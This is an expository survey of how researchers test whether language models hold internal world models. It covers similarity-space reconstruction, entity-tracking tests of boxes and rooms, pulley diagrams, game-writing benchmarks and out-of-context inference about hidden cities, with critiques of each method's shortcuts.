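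Fine-tuning the Othello transformer for longer barely changed its scores, which went from 0.712 and 0.619 after 50 updates to 0.714 and 0.629 after 500. The scores would probably have kept rising if the network had been slowly building a representation of the board from the new labels. They may instead depend mainly on the network's state before fine-tuning and on the examples it received.

A researcher can also limit how much the network changes. If she freezes its weights and trains only a linear function of its activations, she is using an ordinary linear probe, and any information it finds must already be in the activations. Fine-tuning every weight, however, can create representations the network didn't have before. Giving the model examples in a prompt doesn't change its weights, so if it generalises correctly from them, it must already have had the ability to do so, though it may work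 out the state only when the task requires it. With this method, the researcher also needs to see only the model's answers.

A negative result from this probe is harder to interpret than a positive one. A network may represent the full board in an earlier layer but learn a cruder rule because that rule fits 100 examples. Large updates may damage a representation before the network can use it. The researcher may also have chosen the wrong candidate world model, since the probe tests only the states she proposes. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and would like a method that constructs the candidate from the network's behaviour.

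## Reconstructing similarity spaces and maps from a model's answers

Psychologists can build a candidate representation from people's answers alone. They ask people how similar things are, turn the ratings into distances and look for an arrangement of points with those distances. Researchers can do the same with a language model, even if they can't see its weights.

### Four colours on a plane

Suppose a researcher asks a language model to rate the similarity of four colours in pairs, from 0 to 1. She subtracts each rating from 1 and multiplies by 10 to get a distance, so a rating of 0.6 for red and yellow becomes a distance of 4:

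| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Yellow | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

She puts red at (0, 0) and yellow at (4, 0). Green is 5 from red and 3 from yellow, so x² + y² = 25 and (x − 4)² + y² = 9. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x = 4, which puts green at (4, 3) or (4, −3). The two options are mirror images, and she picks (4, 3). The same calculation puts blue at (0, 3) or (0, −3), and only (0, 3) is 4 from green. Although nobody asked the model about the colour wheel, the colours form a rectangle whose corners follow the wheel's order of red, yellow, green and blue.

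The distance between green and blue also tests whether the colours fit on a plane, because no arrangement would have fitted if it had been 1. The test becomes harder to pass with more items, because n items have n(n − 1)/2 distances, but only 2n − 3 numbers are needed to describe an arrangement on a plane. For 14 colours, there are 91 distances and 25 numbers.

Real ratings never fit exactly, so a program searches for the arrangement with the smallest misfit. This is multidimensional scaling. The nonmetric version, which goes back to Roger Shepard's work in 1962, uses only the order of the ratings. A common measure of misfit is

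stress = √( Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j, and the d̂ᵢⱼ are the closest numbers to those distances that follow the order of the ratings. Stress is zero if the most similar pair is closest together, the next most similar pair is next closest, and so on. With n − 1 dimensions, n items can always fit, so a good fit is informative only if it takes few dimensions. The axes also have no meaning of their own, because rotating the whole picture leaves every distance the same.

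Shepard and Susan Chipman (1970) gave a reason to connect such a picture to a system's internals. The internal states that stand for red, orange and blue can be related to one another as the colours are, with red closer to orange than to blue, even though the state for red doesn't have to be red. They called this a second-order isomorphism because the correspondence is between relations, not between a state and its colour. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) trace to this idea a family of methods that compare two sets of relations among the same objects.

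The idea resembles Craik's "relation-structure", except that Craik wanted a mechanism that could be run. A similarity space is static, so it is a map on Andreas's scale. A space reconstructed from a model's ratings is evidence about its internal representations only if the ratings depend on how close its internal states are to each other. A table of stored ratings would produce the same space, and so would a different representational format paired with a process that compensates for the difference, as Anderson described.

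### Pitch, colour and consonants

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, applied the method to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received text in place of the colours and sounds, such as the code #FF0000 for red or a frequency for a tone. Each prompt described the task, gave three pairs with people's ratings of them, and ended with a new pair for the model to rate. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data:

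| Domain | Items | Human data | Correlation (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | new | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones | already published | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | already published | 0.84 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | new | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours | already published | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | already published | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

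Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's similarity ratings produced the colour wheel and arranged consonants by how speakers produce them. GPT-4's agreement with people on consonants is stronger than it looks, because people's own ratings had a reliability of only 0.63, which limits how closely a model's ratings can match them.

For pitch, GPT-3's similarity ratings fell as the tones moved apart but rose sharply at 12 semitones, or one octave, where one frequency is double the other. People also hear tones an octave apart as alike. In a three-dimensional map based on the ratings, the tones formed a helix with one turn per octave, a shape psychologists have also found with human listeners.

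The helix is weaker evidence than the rise in similarity at the octave. Before computing the helix, Marjieh and colleagues replaced each rating with the average for all pairs the same number of semitones apart, which made similarity depend only on the interval. A smooth curve in three dimensions on which distance depends only on the interval has to be a straight line, a circle or a helix. Much of the helix's regularity therefore came from the averaging, though its turns came from the rise at the octave.

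A model might also get these results by repeating its training data. Four of the six human datasets were published before the models were trained. The other two were new, and GPT-4 came close to the reliability of the human ratings on both, so copying a published table can't explain those results. To check whether the models relied on tables of musical note frequencies, the researchers shifted each tone by a tenth of a semitone. GPT-4's correlation rose slightly, to 0.95.

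Neither control excludes a more general kind of repetition. Introductions to music explain that notes an octave apart sound alike, and a model that applied this rule to any two frequencies would produce the rise. The shifted tones still had ratios within about 1.2% of 2, so they were easy to recognise as roughly double. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned the octave for 10 of the 13 pairs an octave apart. For consonants, 78% of its explanations contained the word "articulation".

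Applying a general rule to new frequencies is still more than repeating stored answers, but the rule may be about people rather than sound. Each prompt contained three human ratings, so the model may have been predicting what people would say. The recovered space could then be that of the listeners the model was imitating. As with the blogger who puts the capital in Sydney, the researcher has to decide which world she wants to recover.

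For colour, the researchers tested several kinds of input. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 when it was given hex codes and at 0.79 when it was given colour names such as "guppie green", so it didn't need to do arithmetic on the codes. The correlation was 0.77 with images of the colours and 0.53 with lists of words that people associated with each colour. The results suggest that text contains most of what GPT-4 needed for this task, though the image condition was at a slight disadvantage because its prompts contained no example ratings.

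Xu, Peng and colleagues reached a less favourable result for about 4,442 word concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The two findings are compatible because colours and tones lie on scales that many texts describe with codes and numbers, while few texts explain how a saddle feels or what a cellar smells like.

### Numbers as quantities and as strings

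Similarity is ambiguous, so a model has to interpret the question before answering. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers then tried to reproduce the ratings from two measures of distance.

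Edit distance treats a number as a string and counts the digits that someone would have to change, insert or delete. It is 1 for 785 and 685, and 2 for 785 and 791. The numerical distance is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

apart from a tiny constant that allows for zero. The exponential is just the smaller number divided by the larger, so 785 and 685 are 0.127 apart, while 785 and 791 are only 0.008 apart.

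A weighted sum of the two explained most of the variation in the ratings, and more than either did alone. Marjieh and colleagues also tried writing the numbers as int(785), which in many programming languages marks an integer, and as str(785), which marks a string. These are the average values of R² for the six models:

| How the prompt wrote the numbers | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
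|---|---|---|---|
| 785 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int(785) | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| str(785) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The wording shifted the ratings in the expected direction but did not remove either component. Marjieh and colleagues call the representation "entangled". The models may instead hold both kinds of information separately and combine them when a question doesn't specify which one matters. A single table of ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities. Linear probes trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8b could recover each distance, though they recovered the numerical one much more accurately.

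People's similarity judgments depend on instructions too. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* asked different groups to compare the same 190 objects by appearance, by use or by where someone would find them, and built a separate model of similarity for each criterion. A similarity space therefore depends on the question asked as well as on the person or model answering it.

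A model may also find some numbers easier to write than others, which could affect its ratings. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A common rating such as 0.8 might have the same advantage over 0.7. Reasoning models, which Marjieh and colleagues did not test, could also write out a rule for similarity and calculate each rating from it, in which case the recovered space would show that rule.

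### Choosing the odd one out

Asking for a choice among three objects avoids the rating scale. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the human version, in which people see three of 1,854 objects and choose the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk might go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but if the third object is wine, milk might go with the wine instead, because both are drinks.

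*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2024) collected 4.7 million such choices from language models. The human database, THINGS, is about the same size and comes from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of 1,854 objects, so 4.7 million choices cover at most 0.44% of them, and the rest can be predicted only if the answers have some regularity.

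Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, name the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and the method as sparse positive similarity embedding. The method gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them zero. The similarity of two objects is the product of their lists, entry by entry, added up. The probability that someone pairs i with j and leaves out k is

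P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

For example, let the three entries stand for food, drink and furniture, with tomato at (1, 0, 0), milk at (1, 1, 0), wine at (1, 2, 0) and a table at (0, 0, 2). When the third object is the table, the probability of pairing tomato with milk is e/(e + 2), or 58%. When it is wine, the dot product for milk and wine is 3, and the probability of pairing tomato with milk drops to 11%. The numbers for tomato and milk are the same in both cases, so a model's answers can change with context even when its representations don't.

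Du and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions from the choices. Many were easy to name, such as one for animals and one for fine-grained patterns. The number of dimensions depends partly on how strongly the method favours zeros and how many choices it receives, so 66 is not a count of features inside the model. The same method produced the human dimensions, and its preference for short lists of positive numbers could make any two sets of dimensions look more alike. Ramidi and Scharp raise the general possibility that a shared structure comes from the algorithms that extract it.

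The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reports that multimodal models, which also handle images, matched people's choices better than the other models. In the sensory study, by contrast, GPT-4's advantage over the other models was no greater for colour than for pitch. The difference may be due to the objects tested, since pictures probably help more with the shape of a saddle than with a colour code.

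*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that people agree with one another on these choices only about 68% of the time, which limits how well any model could match them. Guessing would achieve 33%. The paper's predictions, made from the internal representations of LLaMA3-70B, stayed below the 68% limit.

### Tversky's objection

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity judgments can't be distances because they break rules that every distance obeys. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, but people said that North Korea was more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct route from a to c is never longer than a route through b. But Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union in politics,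 while Jamaica and the Soviet Union had very little in common.

Tversky proposed to compare features instead. If A and B are the features of a and b, then

s(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A but not B) − β·f(B but not A),

where f measures how much a set of features matters. Suppose f counts features, and someone knows three features that the two countries share, one that only North Korea has and six that only China has. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, and that of China to North Korea is 3 − 3 − 0.1 = −0.1. The judgment is asymmetric because α is larger than β, so the features of the first country count for more.

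Ku and colleagues regard this debate as directly relevant to AI systems, which represent information as vectors. The number study can't settle it, because Marjieh and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the two answers, which makes the result symmetric even if the two answers differed. Researchers who want to test Tversky's objection should report the two answers separately and repeat each question to find out how much of the difference is noise.

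An asymmetry would refute the claim that ratings are distances, but the model could still have a space. It could represent countries as points and then favour whichever country the question mentions second, perhaps because the word order suggests a standard of comparison. Violations of the triangle inequality are even weaker evidence against a space. Adding a constant c to every distance lengthens the direct route between two points by c and the route through a third point by 2c, so a large enough c removes every violation. Nonmetric scaling allows this change because it uses only the order of the ratings, which adding a constant preserves.

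### Rocks and the categories people learn

If a recovered space reflects a real representation, it should predict more than the ratings that produced it. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, using 360 photographs of rocks. They asked models that read both images and text to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. They then used nonmetric scaling to place the rocks in eight dimensions, as an earlier study of people had done.

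Because the axes of such a space are arbitrary, the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's space to match the human one as closely as possible. They then correlated the positions of the rocks along each dimension:

| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Organisation | 0.80 | 0.72 |
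| Strength of colour | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Rough or smooth | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Possibly shape | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Red or green | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The rotation can't have created these correlations, because it adjusts only a few dozen numbers to match 2,880 coordinates. The prompt's wording mattered little here. When a second prompt told GPT-4o to use the middle of the scale more, the new ratings correlated at 0.92 with the first set and gave a nearly identical arrangement.

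A dimension that is missing from a recovered similarity space may still be present in the model's ratings. Sanders and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between GPT-4o's and humans' red-green dimensions for rocks, which suggested that the model's ratings barely distinguished red rocks from green ones. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used ten dimensions for GPT-4o's space before matching it to the eight-dimensional human space.

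The researchers next used the spaces to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. In their model, the probability that someone puts rock i in category J increases with its total similarity to the known members of J,

Σ exp(−c·d(i, j)), summed over the members j of J,

relative to the same total for all ten categories. Here d is the distance in the recovered space, and c controls how fast similarity falls with distance. (The full version has two more adjustable numbers.) GPT-4o's space explained 89.5% of the variation in people's choices, more than the 83.5% for the space built from people's own ratings. With five extra dimensions that people had rated separately, the figures were 92.8% and 92.1%.

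Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gives a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs in the human study had only one or two ratings. A close match between dimensions didn't guarantee good predictions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest average correlation of the models in the table, but its space explained only 75.7% of the variation.

The experiment looked at how people categorize rocks. The result shows that GPT-4o's ratings contain accurate information about how rocks look to people, which is what a psychologist needs. It doesn't show that GPT-4o uses the similarity space reconstructed from those ratings when it sorts rocks itself. To test that, a researcher would have to teach GPT-4o the ten categories and check whether it confuses categories that are close together in that space.

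### Ratings and the model's own decisions

Marjieh and colleagues tested the models' own decisions in the number study. They told each model that it needed a compound at 785 parts per million and had two test tubes, one at 685 and one at 791. The second is numerically closer, but the first shares more digits with 785. The researchers counted how often each model chose the tube with more shared digits.

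| Model | Numerical distance alone (R²) | Edit distance alone (R²) | Wrong tube, three digits | Wrong tube, five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0.78 | 0.11 | 11.38% | 19.04% |

GPT-4o's similarity ratings depended far more on shared digits than Llama's did, yet GPT-4o made hundreds of times fewer mistakes with three-digit numbers. If the ratings showed how the models represent numbers, it should have made more. It probably did better because the test-tube task makes clear which kind of similarity matters, and GPT-4o was better at using the relevant information. The ratings still showed that both kinds of information were available, but not which one the model would use.

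The results for colour are mixed. Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name 330 colours from a list of 15 names. Its choices agreed moderately with those of English speakers. The agreement was 0.59 on an index where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.73 to 0.75 between separate groups of people. GPT-4 called 46 of the colours turquoise, compared with only 15 for people. When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 separated light blue (*goluboj*) from darker blue (*sinij*), as Russian speakers do.

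The researchers point out that the language of the prompt could change GPT-4's colour space, or only which names apply to which parts of a fixed space. When they also tried two other coordinate systems for colour, GPT-4's similarity ratings still matched people's, but its naming got worse. If GPT-4 used one representation of colour for both tasks, a new notation should have worsened both or neither, unless naming needs more precision. GPT-4 may instead have learned to name colours largely from web pages, where hex codes are common.

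*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) makes the same comparison for concepts. It estimated the structure of 30 items in more than one way, including from lists of features and from choices of which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. For people, a three-dimensional space built from the choices predicted new choices with 75% accuracy, as well as people agree with each other. The structure was coherent across tasks in people but not in language models. The design is good because it doesn't assume which task reveals the true structure. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones might do better.

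### Drawing the Earth

Geography is a useful check on the method because the correct map is known. If a researcher asks a model for the distances between cities in one country and applies multidimensional scaling, she should get a recognisable map, possibly rotated or reversed. For the whole Earth, accurate surface distances don't fit a flat map or a Euclidean space with more dimensions. For example, the North Pole and the point on the equator at longitude 90° are each 10,000 km from the equatorial points at 0° and 180°, which are 20,000 km apart. In a Euclidean space, the pole and the 90° point would both have to be at the midpoint of the line between the other two, but they are 10,000 km from each other.

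The problem disappears if the researcher converts each distance over the surface into the straight line through the Earth,

c = 2R·sin(d/2R),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The pole and the 90° point are then about 9,010 km apart, the points at 0° and 180° are about 12,740 km apart, and all four fit in three dimensions. A model whose answers fitted a globe and not a plane would have distances consistent with a round Earth. It might also have stored the cities' coordinates and calculated the distances with a formula.

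The 2025 post *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* maps a model's answers more directly, by asking it at each coordinate whether there is land or water and drawing the result. With a point every two degrees, a world map takes 16,200 questions. Accuracy alone would be a poor score for such a map, because a model that always answered "water" would be right for about 71% of the Earth's surface. Points on a grid in degrees also get closer together towards the poles, so each answer at latitude 60° should count half as much as one at the equator.

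A land and water map is weaker evidence of spatial structure than a map from multidimensional scaling, because the researcher supplies the layout. The answers for 10° north, 20° east and 10° north, 22° east appear side by side whether or not the model treats the two places as neighbours. A table of 16,200 stored answers would give a perfect map. No text is likely to contain that table, but many texts list towns with their coordinates, and a model could answer "land" whenever the numbers resemble those of a town in its training data. Empty deserts and large lakes are therefore better test points than populated coasts. Changing the notation, for example from decimals to minutes and seconds, would also help to separate knowledge of places from familiarity with certain strings of digits.

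Researchers can also use the map to predict the model's answers to another kind of question. For example, they could ask where a ship sailing due east from Port Elizabeth in South Africa would reach land, and compare the answer with the coasts on the map. The correct answer is south-western Australia. The model could have learned correct answers to both kinds of question from separate texts, so shared mistakes would be more informative. If the map put Australia five degrees too far west and the model also put the ship's landfall five degrees too far west, both answers would probably depend on the same representation.

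## Questions about a described situation

A map drawn from a model's answers mostly shows what the model learned about places in training. Researchers usually test whether a model can keep track of change by inventing a situation that no training text contains. They describe the situation, then a change to it, and ask what is now true, as with Anna and her cup.

### Two orders of the same moves

If an easier rule would also have given the right answer, that answer is not good evidence that a model represents the described state. Suppose an apple is in Box 1, a bell is in Box 2 and Box 3 is empty. If the instructions are "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2" and then "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 3", both objects end up in Box 3. If the order is reversed, the apple ends up in Box 2 and the bell in Box 3.

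A system that tracks the boxes gets both versions right. One heuristic repeats the opening description. A better one applies each move to the opening description, as if no other move had happened:

| | Box 1 first: Box 2 holds | Box 1 first: Box 3 holds | Box 2 first: Box 2 holds | Box 2 first: Box 3 holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracker | nothing | apple, bell | apple | bell |
| Repeats the opening | bell | nothing | bell | nothing |
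| Applies each move to the opening | apple | bell | apple | bell |

Swapping the order of the instructions changes the answer but keeps the same words, so any rule that ignores order must get at least one version wrong. The better heuristic is always right when Box 2 goes first, so a test that used only that order would never expose it.

A model can't have stored the answer for a combination it has never seen. With 100 objects and seven boxes, there are about 8 × 10¹³ ways to put one object in each box, even before any object is moved. The researcher also has to check that the answer can't be guessed from a single word.

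### Beakers and boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, showed how much such cues can matter by reanalysing a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas. In that study, language models read about seven beakers of coloured liquid and a series of instructions, and a probe predicted the beakers' contents from the models' activations with 75–76% accuracy. But each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the beaker states had not changed from the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had become empty, which an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" reveals without any tracking. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in only 3.1% of the rest.

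Kim and Schuster's own test has seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and 12 random instructions to add, remove or move objects. No instruction empties a box outright. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right objects. They compared the models with a strong baseline that picks up to three objects at random from those that appeared in the same clause as the box.

GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description, but a GPT-3.5 model beat the baseline and was still right in more than 25% of cases after seven changes to a box. It also beat the baseline when some instructions moved the "contents" of a box without naming them, though its advantage shrank quickly as changes accumulated. Unlike the GPT-3 models, the GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of code. Kim and Schuster speculate that models learn tracking better from code, in which variables change value,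 than from prose. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) extended the comparison to open models and also found a benefit from code.

In the main version of the test, every instruction names its objects and no two objects share a name. A model can therefore find the apple using only the last instruction that mentions it. By doing the same for every object, it can answer every question correctly without keeping a record of the boxes. Unlike the heuristics in the table, this last-mention rule is sound for this version of the test, but the model applies it by searching the text after it gets a question. The rule fails when an instruction moves a box's contents without naming them.

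### Tidying a room

More recent results look much better. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) replaced the boxes with short stories in which someone tidies a room, moving up to four objects among up to four containers. The 48 people tested were 75.3% accurate when they had to name an object's final location and 79.3% accurate when they chose between two options. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were close to perfect at every level of difficulty. For models, the choice version compared the probabilities they gave to a correct and an incorrect next sentence. In this version, a model with only 410 million parameters matched people.

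The comparison somewhat favours the models, because people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, apparently from memory, while a transformer can look back at every word. The test also has the same weakness as the original boxes test. In all 11 published examples that ask for a location, the answer is the last container in the last sentence that names the object.

The choice version may be easier still. In three of the first five published pairs, the incorrect sentence has the character pick up the object from a container that the story never mentioned. A model could reject that sentence simply by favouring words that have already appeared. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced keys and scarves with invented words, or with absurd objects such as volcanoes, and accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. This rules out guesses based on where keys usually go. But the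 containers kept their names, so a model could still rely on the last-mention rule or favour words that have already appeared.

These results contradict the claim that small models can't follow simple stories, but they don't show that the models keep a running record of the room.

### Objects removed from everywhere

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record in the activations of models doing the boxes task. At the last word before CodeLlama-13B's answer, linear probes identified which objects were in the box named in the question with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model seems to collect the relevant facts once the question names a box, much as the last-mention rule would.

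The researchers also found an odd shortcut. When an instruction removes an object from a box, the model marks the object's name in a way that makes it a less likely answer for every box. In Kim and Schuster's data this never causes an error, because there is only one object of each kind and a removed object really is nowhere. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new kinds of question in which the shortcut would give a wrong answer, and counted how often the models left out the object:

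| Situation | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; an instruction removes it from Box 0 | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3; an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1; the next puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is not quite fair, because a reader might think the writer meant Box 3. The third is the clearest, and the larger model almost always got it right. But the second shows that a model can do well on the standard test and still confuse two pills in about a quarter of cases. When the researchers erased the mark from the activations, the missing object reappeared in 59% to 74% of the failures of the first two kinds, so the shortcut causes many of them.

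Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol's falling accuracy on *Grid-Bench* suggests that long sequences are still a problem for newer models, but it doesn't show whether they still suppress removed objects.

### Pulleys that lift nothing

A model may have to work out a machine's behaviour from how its parts connect, whereas the contents of a box are stated somewhere in the text. In *LLM world models are mental*, the psychologists Cole Robertson and Philip Wolff gave models the drawing code for diagrams of pulley systems and asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which the pulleys reduce the force needed to lift a weight. They included pulleys that only redirect the rope, so that counting pulleys would not give the exact answer.

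The 810 diagrams were divided equally among mechanical advantages of 1 to 5, so a model that always answered "3" would have scored 20%. The four models scored between 23.1% and 26.1%. Their estimates depended mainly on the number of pulleys. Once the researchers had accounted for that and the other features of the diagrams, the true mechanical advantage helped to predict only GPT-4o's estimates, and only slightly.

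Two further studies removed the cue by pairing a working system with a useless one that had the same number of pulleys. They asked which system had the greater advantage or needed less force. When the useless system's parts were in random places, the models chose correctly 71% to 92% of the time. When its parts looked properly connected but pulling the rope had no effect on the weight, GPT-4o scored 55.3% and Claude 3 Opus 46.3%. Robertson and Wolff also swapped left and right in every pair, which reverses the correct answer without changing the systems. A model that understood a pair should get both versions right, but there was no evidence of a positive correlation between the models' scores on the two versions.

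A score near 50% is not exactly equivalent to guessing here, because the researchers counted "they are equal" as wrong. The models still clearly failed, but the problem may have been following ropes through a list of coordinates rather than understanding pulleys. Describing the same systems in plain words would help distinguish these explanations. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may not do as badly.

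### Programs as world models

A model can also write its account of a situation as a program. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2023), in *ByteSized32*, gave GPT-4 the code of a text game, in which a player types actions and reads the results, and asked for a new game about another everyday task. One example game was about putting on sunscreen, and GPT-4 turned it into a game about mosquito repellent. In all, it wrote 96 games:

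| Measure | First attempt | After up to three rounds of error messages |
|---|---|---|
| The game runs without errors | 28.1% | 57.3% |
| Short sequences of actions obey everyday physics | 43% | 51% |
| A person can win the game | 30.2% | 37.5% |

The physical errors are more informative than the crashes. In one game, the player had to put the soil back into a hole before burying the treasure in it. In another, the player could carry water without a container. Error messages doubled the number of games that ran, but they contain no information about how soil or water behaves. Among games with at least some realistic sequences, the average share of sequences that were realistic rose only from 58% to 62%. *ByteSized32Refactored* (2025), which reorganised the example games so that new ones could reuse more of their code, reports mixed results with GPT-4o.

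Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain that the games serve as a proxy because a model that can write a working simulation of a task can perhaps also simulate the task internally. They call the result "very tentative evidence" that GPT-4 represents how the objects interact. Even that may overstate what the share of games that run can show, since it measures programming as much as knowledge of the world. A programmer can also write a simulator for a situation too complicated to simulate in her head.

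GPT-4 also had to play the games, exploring an environment it had not seen. Compared with human players, it underestimated by about half how many games could be won. It may have explored badly, or forgotten or misunderstood what it found. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could let a model explore and then ask it about things it had already observed, such as what a lever did or which room a door led to.

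### Heuristics and represented dynamics

Millière and Buckner think the whole field has this kind of difficulty. In their view, there is no standard test for world models, partly because the term is vague and partly because it is hard to design an experiment that reliably separates shallow heuristics from a representation of how an environment works. They still think behavioural tests are useful if memorised shortcuts can't solve the problems, but they look mainly to a model's internals for confirmation.

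The experiments with boxes and pulleys suggest two replies. The first is that a test can distinguish a represented state from a particular heuristic once someone has identified that heuristic. Tang and colleagues identified one by looking inside the models, and after that anyone could check for it with a question about two pills. Each such test checks for only one heuristic, so a model that passes may still use another that nobody has thought of.

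The other reply is that the two options are less distinct than they sound. Robertson and Wolff point out that counting pulleys works as well as it does because more pulleys tend to give a greater mechanical advantage. A model that counts them has learned something true about pulley systems, though not how a rope transmits force. Yetman made a similar point about letter pairs, that a heuristic can represent something other than what the researcher had in mind. This seems right, but the distinction is still useful, because a system that only counts pulleys will about half the time choose the machine that lifts nothing.

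### A city known only by its distances

In all these tests, the description is in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, instead spread the evidence across thousands of training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about a city identified only as City 50337, such as that it is 16,900 km from Sydney, and then asked the model which city it was.

One distance puts the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another known city, usually leaves two possible points, and a third decides between them. The researchers used five hidden cities, including Paris and Tokyo, with about 5,000 slightly inaccurate statements for each. They left out known cities within 2,000 km so that the model could not just name a close neighbour. The fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that knew only which five cities were involved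 and guessed among them would have scored 20%. When asked what people eat in the hidden city, the fine-tuned models gave the right food a 57% probability against alternatives from neighbouring countries.

A table of stored distances would answer the training questions but not the one about food. The model could conceivably recall many of the statements when asked and work out the city from them. Treutlein and colleagues think this unlikely because GPT-3.5 essentially failed to work out the city when they put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning. The comparison is a little uneven, since fine-tuning used far more statements, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made almost no difference.

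The models did not use the inferred location in every answer, however. Their estimates were off by an average of 283 km for distant cities and were worse for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one. A model that calculated distances from its knowledge that City 50337 was Paris should have had no special trouble with nearby cities such as London. The researchers suspect that the models had difficulty producing distances shorter than any in their training examples.

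Other versions of the experiment hid the bias of a coin or the definition of a function. Researchers fine-tuned 24 models, each on a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. For 22 of them, the researchers could tell which coin the model had trained on from the probability it gave to a bias of 80%. Reliably distinguishing the two coins takes at least 122 flips, so a handful of examples could not have been enough. The models did poorly in absolute terms when two unnamed functions were mixed together. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) places these results alongside a later finding that models can describe the behaviour they are being trained to display.

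### The state in the model's own text

Treutlein and colleagues allowed no written reasoning, so any inference had to happen within the network. Many current models write at length before they answer, so the text can contain the state. In the example with the apple and the bell, a model might write after the first move, "Box 1: empty. Box 2: apple, bell. Box 3: empty." It then needs only that line and the next instruction to carry out the next move. It doesn't have to combine the whole history in a single pass through its layers, which can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. According to Tang and colleagues, writing also helps because some of the information about which box an instruction affected fades as more text follows, and written steps keep the relevant text short.

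Even the format of the answer can affect accuracy. Kim and Schuster found that the GPT models were more accurate when they listed the contents of all seven boxes than when they gave the contents of just one. Perhaps the list helped because an object already listed in one box couldn't be in another.

Errors can still accumulate in written notes, because each update starts from the previous line and a mistake there carries over.

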